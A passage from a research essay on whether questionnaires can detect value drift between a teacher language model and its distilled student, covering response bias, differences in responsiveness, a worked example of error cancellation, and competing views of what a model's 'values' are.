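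A researcher could apply the same method to a teacher and its distilled student. If both models' answers changed and the corresponding internal directions changed with them, a new tendency to choose high numbers would be a less likely explanation. The main obstacle is that activations in models with different architectures aren't directly comparable, so the researcher would have to find the directions separately in each model and compare their effects.

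### When errors cancel

A researcher might reply that drift studies don't need a valid score for either model. If a bathroom scale reads two kilos too high, it still gives the correct difference between two people's weights. Similarly, a questionnaire's errors might cancel when we subtract the teacher's score from the student's.

To see when this works, measure everything from the middle of the answer scale. Let w be the model's actual position, b its response bias, and λ how strongly its answers respond to that position. Its expected score is λw + b. With T for the teacher and S for the student, the gap is

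score_S − score_T = λ_S(w_S − w_T) + (λ_S − λ_T)w_T + (b_S − b_T)

Only the first term reflects a difference in values. The other terms vanish if the two models have the same λ and the same b or, in special cases, if the two errors happen to offset each other.

Suppose a teacher and two students all have the same position, w = 0.8. The teacher has λ = 1 and bias b = 0.1. One student agrees more readily with everything, with b = 0.6. The other has the teacher's bias but responds less to the content, with λ = 0.6. The table shows the gaps a researcher would find after flipping the scores of reversed items so that a higher score always means more of the trait.

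| Student | Ordinary items | Reversed items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Less responsive | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.32 |

Neither student's values have drifted. Using equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items corrects the error for the agreeable student but not for the unresponsive one, whose answers are more neutral than its teacher's on every kind of item. Subtracting a respondent's average over all items, as researchers do with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, has the same limitation.

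Distillation probably leaves teacher and student with different errors. Many developers distil a proprietary model into an open-weight one, and Meyer and colleagues found that the average response bias was about twice as large in open-weight models as in proprietary ones (0.48 against 0.23). A difference in size is a less convincing reason to expect this, since bias fell only slightly with size among open-weight models. Models from the same developer can also have different errors. On the component that Plisiecki and colleagues identified, where scores ran from about −10 to 8, GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.3.

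Models can also differ in how strongly their answers respond. Yu and colleagues found that instruction tuning more than tripled the effect of their internal pushes on questionnaire scores in Llama-3.1-8B and multiplied it by 20 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen models, it reduced the effect to between a quarter and a half of its original size. These ratios are not estimates of λ, because an imposed push isn't the same as a difference in values. But they make it risky to assume that λ is equal in a Llama teacher and a Qwen student.

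Errors can also mislead when the teacher and student share them. Suppose a student copies only its teacher's habit of agreeing, so that its bias rises from 0.1 to 0.6, while the control student's stays at 0.1. The teacher's and student's errors now cancel, but the student has still moved 0.5 towards its teacher on ordinary items and the control hasn't moved. The usual calculation would therefore report an inheritance of 0.5, even though the student inherited a habit of answering surveys and not the teacher's values.

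As with format effects, errors are most likely to cancel between two students of opposed teachers. Researchers can check this by using balanced items to estimate b separately for each model, even with only one teacher and one student.

Estimating λ is harder because it requires many respondents with different positions. Researchers can create them by assigning personas to a model, but that measures how well the model imitates people. They could get closer to λ by training many students towards known mixtures of opinion, as Liu and colleagues did with their teachers, and measuring how steeply the answers rise with the mixture.

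### What a claim of drift can mean

Whether a survey can show value drift depends partly on what one takes a value to be.

On one view, a value is a disposition to act. Wang and colleagues define preferences as dispositions to choose one thing over another, which avoids the question of whether models feel anything. Under this definition, a researcher can claim that "the student has become more willing to risk injuries to meet a deadline" only after a test in which the student makes that kind of choice. A change in its survey answers is at most a reason to run the test, and it may not be a very strong one, because self-descriptions predicted behaviour poorly across 25 models.

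Much of what a chatbot does, though, is talk to people. Someone who asks it whether abortion is justifiable gets an answer that may affect what they think, regardless of what the model would do as an agent. If we define a model's values as the stances it takes in conversation, a researcher can claim that the student supports abortion rights more often than its teacher when users ask about them. The researcher needs consistent answers and a realistic format to support this claim, but doesn't need to show that models and people interpret a questionnaire the same way. The claim doesn't extend to what the student would do in other tasks, such as screening job applicants.

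A third view treats the answers as role-play, with the default assistant as one more character. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes work in which models fitted their moral justifications to the political identity in the prompt. *Exploring the value-action gap* (Lakerveld, 2026) gives this view some support. Describing a person's cultural values to a model usually brought its stated values and chosen actions closer together. When Qwen3.6 27B played people with moderate views, the average distance between them fell from 0.64 to 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 2. Part of the fall may occur simply because moderate answers lie close together. But playing people with extreme views also produced a better match in direction, with a score of 0.80 against 0.69 for the default.

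A role and a model's own values may not be fully separable. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found that the values a model expresses by default and those it expresses when prompted share internal directions. The arrangement of these directions resembles Schwartz's circle, which places similar values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. On the role-play view, a drift study can claim that the student's default character under a particular system prompt has changed. The study should also check whether a short instruction restores the teacher's answers. If it does, the student can still play the old character but no longer does so by default.

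"Value" may be the wrong concept for a language model. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a model's score on a human test can't be treated as equivalent to a person's unless researchers first establish measurement invariance. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) keeps the words "belief" and "value" but uses them only to describe measured behaviour and internal representations. Someone who doubts that models have values can still accept that distillation changed the probabilities of certain answers, and can measure how much with any distance measure or significance test that applies to those probabilities.

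On the sceptic's view, a model's survey answers give no reason to expect anything about questions it wasn't asked. That seems too strict. Pushing a model along one internal direction shifts its answers on several questionnaires, and the students in the opinion-poll experiment differed about as much on questions outside their teachers' training as on those within it. Something more general than individual answers can therefore change, though a survey alone can't establish whether it is a value or a habit of answering.
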